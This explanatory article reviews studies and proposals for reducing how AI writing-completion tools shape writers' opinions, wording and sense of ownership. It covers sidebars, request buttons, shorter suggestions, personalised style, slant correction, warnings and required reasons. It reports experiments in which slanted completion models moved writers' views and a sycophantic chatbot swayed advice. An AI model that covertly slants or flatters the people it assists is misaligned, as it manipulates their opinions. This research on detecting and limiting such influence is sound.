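Completion tools help people express ideas they already have, but they also supply new ones. Bhat and colleagues propose separating these functions, with completions appearing at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear. Suggestions that could change the topic or opinion would appear less often, in a sidebar the writer can choose to consult. The proposal is based on their interviews with people who interrupted their own thinking to read suggestions, but Bhat and colleagues have not tested it.

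Software can't easily tell when a writer's direction is clear, but a sentence already begun is a rough sign. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, the slanted model's suggestions favored its side less often when they finished a writer's sentence than when they supplied a whole one. A tool that only finished sentences would therefore probably pass on less of a model's slant, though still a good deal of it.

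On a phone keyboard, the equivalent would be to show suggestions only after the writer types the first letter of each word, though this too is untested. Someone who wants to write "baseball player" and has typed "b" would no longer see "man".

A simpler approach is to show suggestions only when the writer asks for them. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor that suggested one sentence at a time, and only when the writer clicked a button. Their 176 participants wrote a project proposal and a cover letter with it, and an email without AI. Suggestions still supplied about 30 percent of the text in the two assisted tasks, roughly the same share as in the social media experiment, where completions appeared automatically. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that requiring a click makes people use suggestions much less.

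Moving suggestions away from the cursor may not be enough either, because a sidebar that updates by itself can still interrupt. Yin and colleagues built an editor that listed comments and proposed replacements in a panel beside the text. When these arrived while people were typing, participants felt more efficient, but they also kept watching for changes and felt distracted and influenced.

### Writing down a position first

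Mor Naaman, who worked on the opinion experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, because "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine".

*Timing Matters* (2025) offers some support for this habit. In its experiment, 60 people listed ideas in support of a claim, such as that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain health conditions. Some used a chatbot from the start, while others first thought of ideas alone. Those who started alone felt more ownership of their ideas (5.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), and their ideas overlapped less with the chatbot's (a score of 0.65 versus 0.90). They took about two minutes longer on average.

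The overlap score has a weakness. For each of a person's ideas, it combines the similarity s to every one of the k ideas the chatbot offered:

score = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²)

If every similarity is 0.3, the score is 0.6 with four chatbot ideas and 0.85 with eight, even though the person's ideas are no closer to the chatbot's. People who had the chatbot from the start may have asked it for more ideas, so the lower score for those who began alone doesn't show that their ideas were more original.

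Having an opinion in advance is evidently not enough to prevent the influence. In the second of the 2026 opinion experiments, people had stated their views weeks earlier and still moved towards the assistant's side. But ticking a box on a survey takes much less work than writing out reasons, and the film reviewers who had already formed an idea kept it. A direct test would have some participants write down three points before completions appear, then compare their essays and opinions with everyone else's. Until someone runs that test, Naaman's habit is a sensible precaution for an opinion piece but too much trouble for a text message.

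### Shorter suggestions, or fewer

Shorter suggestions might influence writers less, because longer ones can carry more ideas. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), 131 people each wrote three argumentative texts of at least 250 words: one unaided, one with suggested sentences and one with suggested paragraphs. GPT-3 produced up to five suggestions whenever the writer pressed Tab. The table shows the average change from writing unaided.

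| Measure | Suggested sentences | Suggested paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, as rated by others (1 to 7) | -0.29 | +0.18 |
| Writing speed | No significant change | Nearly a fifth faster |
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 20) | -3.66 | -5.65 |
| Influence of the AI, as rated by the writer (1 to 20) | +5.07 | +5.91 |

Writers felt more ownership of their text when the system suggested sentences instead of paragraphs, but they felt almost as much influence and lost the gains in speed and quality that came with paragraphs. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that isolated sentences made writers switch between composing and judging, which broke up their arguments. The writers' ratings of influence are weak evidence, because people in other experiments were poor at noticing influence, and the researchers did not compare the arguments in the texts with those in the suggestions.

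Limiting the number of requests might also reduce the influence. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study with 24 students, gave one group unlimited use of a chatbot and another only three requests. The limited group's essays were less similar to the chatbot's text, and five of its eight members would have submitted the essay as their own work, compared with two of eight in the unlimited group. But the limited chatbot also had instructions to give short, general guidance, so the cap may not have caused these differences.

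Shortening suggestions probably protects a writer's ideas better than their wording. Single-word suggestions can hardly supply an argument, but they still made captions less detailed, and hiding lower-confidence suggestions did not bring the detail back.

### Several options instead of one

A single polished completion can feel like the obvious way to continue. Bhat and colleagues therefore suggest offering alternatives, with cues that show how each would change the surrounding text, though this is also only a proposal.

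Existing evidence on offering multiple suggestions is discouraging. In the email experiment by Buschek and colleagues, people accepted more suggested text when they had several phrases to choose from. However, those phrases were the model's most likely continuations, which can all make the same argument in different words, such as five ways of saying that social media makes people lonely.

Suggestions would widen the choice of ideas only if they expressed different views. After "Social media has", a tool might offer one continuation about loneliness and another about keeping in touch with relatives abroad. A writer who saw both could at least compare them, but would still be choosing from the software's list and would have to read more before typing the next word.

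### Suggestions in the writer's own style

The tone of completions alone can affect how people use them. Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, had 738 people write to a manager asking for a promotion. Some saw self-assured completions, some hesitant ones, and some wrote unaided. People who saw self-assured completions took 55 percent of their text from them, compared with 45 percent for people who saw hesitant ones. About 54 percent of the people with hesitant completions felt strongly that the message was theirs, compared with about 43 percent of those with self-assured ones.

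Neither tone was fitted to the individual. But in an exploratory analysis, people who felt that the assistant suited them kept their sense of control even when they accepted a lot of its text. This makes a personal style attractive to designers but also a little worrying, because the sense of control no longer reflects how much the software wrote.

Zhang and colleagues tailored suggestions to the writer. For half of their participants, GPT-4o summarised a sample of the person's writing as five characteristics, such as tone, formality and sentence structure, and the editor added these to its hidden prompt. This raised participants' sense of ownership over their text by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, a little under half of what people lost by using AI. It also increased the share of their text that came from suggestions by about five percentage points.

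A profile of this kind contains nothing about the writer's opinions. If the model tends to suggest the argument about loneliness, it will now suggest it in the writer's usual tone. Writers notice influence more easily when an assistant suits them badly, so a good imitation could make a slant harder to spot. The researchers did not measure ideas or opinions, so their experiment can't show whether that happened. Even the improvement in voice may be modest. They present "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact" as well matched to its writer, but almost anyone could open a cover letter with it.

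Personalising the content can backfire. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 46 people read two opposing articles and then wrote an essay with AI suggestions. When the AI drew only on passages they had highlighted, people highlighted more, but largely to give the AI material. They then edited their essays less and felt less ownership of them than people whose AI used the full articles.

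### Correcting the model

A company could instead try to remove the slant. Röttger and colleagues tried this with whole paragraphs that an AI wrote from people's notes. The paragraphs made the writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position reduced the effect only to 6.2 points, and that reduction could be due to chance.

A more elaborate method worked better. The researchers trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and another to predict from the notes how extreme they would find the writer's own version. The system then generated several paragraphs and chose the one whose predicted rating was closest to that of the writer's version. This cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points, and it is one of the few cases in which a remedy was shown to change the content.

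After the correction, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent, probably because the chosen paragraphs also made them sound less confident and less clear. A company that judges its tool by how often people accept the output would conclude that the correction had made the tool worse.

The method also requires knowing the writer's position, which a completion tool has to infer from a few typed words. If the writer has no position yet, there is none to preserve, and a company can only change what the model tends to suggest. The story experiment showed the limits of this, since writers rejected some of the suggestions that went against a stereotype.

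### Warnings and reasons

General warnings did not protect people in the opinion experiments. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the same pattern for advice from a flattering chatbot. More detailed labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not make them less susceptible to its advice. A warning beside each slanted completion might work better, but no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this.

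Gao and colleagues showed people a chart of GPT-4o's values before they wrote, and it had more effect than most warnings. It reduced the completions' share of the text by an average of 20 percent. The researchers made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey of values, on subjects such as trust and religion. Most of the completions were neutral on those values, so the chart seems to have made people warier of suggestions in general without helping them pick out the biased ones. The experiment did not test whether the chart protected people's opinions from the influence of the completions.

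Requiring people to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a suggestion can help them choose better. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students eight AI suggestions for revising a research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented studies. All the students saw a note that AI can make mistakes. Those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 percent of the flawed ones and 81 percent of the sound ones. Those who also had to write a reason accepted 41 percent of the flawed ones and 86 percent of the sound ones.

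This is the best evidence that changing how writers accept suggestions can affect the text, but it concerns errors. Many of the reasons writers gave were also thin, such as "extra evidence always nice". Slanted suggestions about social media may contain no errors, and a writer could honestly give "I agree with this" as the reason for accepting every one. Asking writers for the strongest opposing point might work better, though Tao and colleagues did not test that.

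Reasons also take time. Among students who didn't simply accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without. That delay may be acceptable for a research proposal, but it would be too long for an email program that makes a suggestion every few seconds.

### What people would lose

Any remedy that makes suggestions rarer, slower or harder to accept also reduces their benefits to the people who use them. In the promotion experiment, people with completions wrote emails averaging 160 words in 304 seconds, compared with 96 words in 364 seconds for people without them. Zhang and colleagues' participants rated writing with suggestions as almost a point less demanding on a seven-point scale.

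Weaker and less practised writers may have the most to lose from limits on suggestions. In Dhillon and colleagues' experiment, suggested paragraphs raised the quality of texts by people who rarely write by about half a point out of seven, but made no significant difference for professionals. In the email experiment, second-language writers used more of the suggested text than native speakers did. They may also value being taken for native speakers. The odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high for the AI-assisted paragraphs that Röttger and colleagues collected as for unaided ones.

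These experiments show little about how the remedies would affect people writing in a second language or people with motor impairments. English was the first language of 93 percent of Dhillon and colleagues' participants, and Zhang and colleagues recruited only people with degrees who lived in English-speaking countries. Even so, requiring a reason for each accepted suggestion would mean more typing for people who rely on suggestions because typing is slow or painful, and a sidebar or request button would add a movement every time.

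Keyboards that suggested a word only after the writer typed its first letter would still save a lot of typing. "See you tomorrow at the station" takes 31 key presses to type in full. If the keyboard always predicts correctly and adds the spaces, a person can type "See" and a space, then tap the other five words, which takes nine presses. Typing the first letter of each of those five words raises the total to 14, still less than half of 31. Real keyboards sometimes predict the wrong word, so the actual saving would be smaller in both cases.

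Slow typists get much of this benefit from help with words they have already chosen, while the influence on opinions comes mainly from longer completions that supply the point itself. A person can therefore give up the longer completions and keep most of the help with typing. The iPhone already allows this, with separate switches for the suggestion bar and inline completions.
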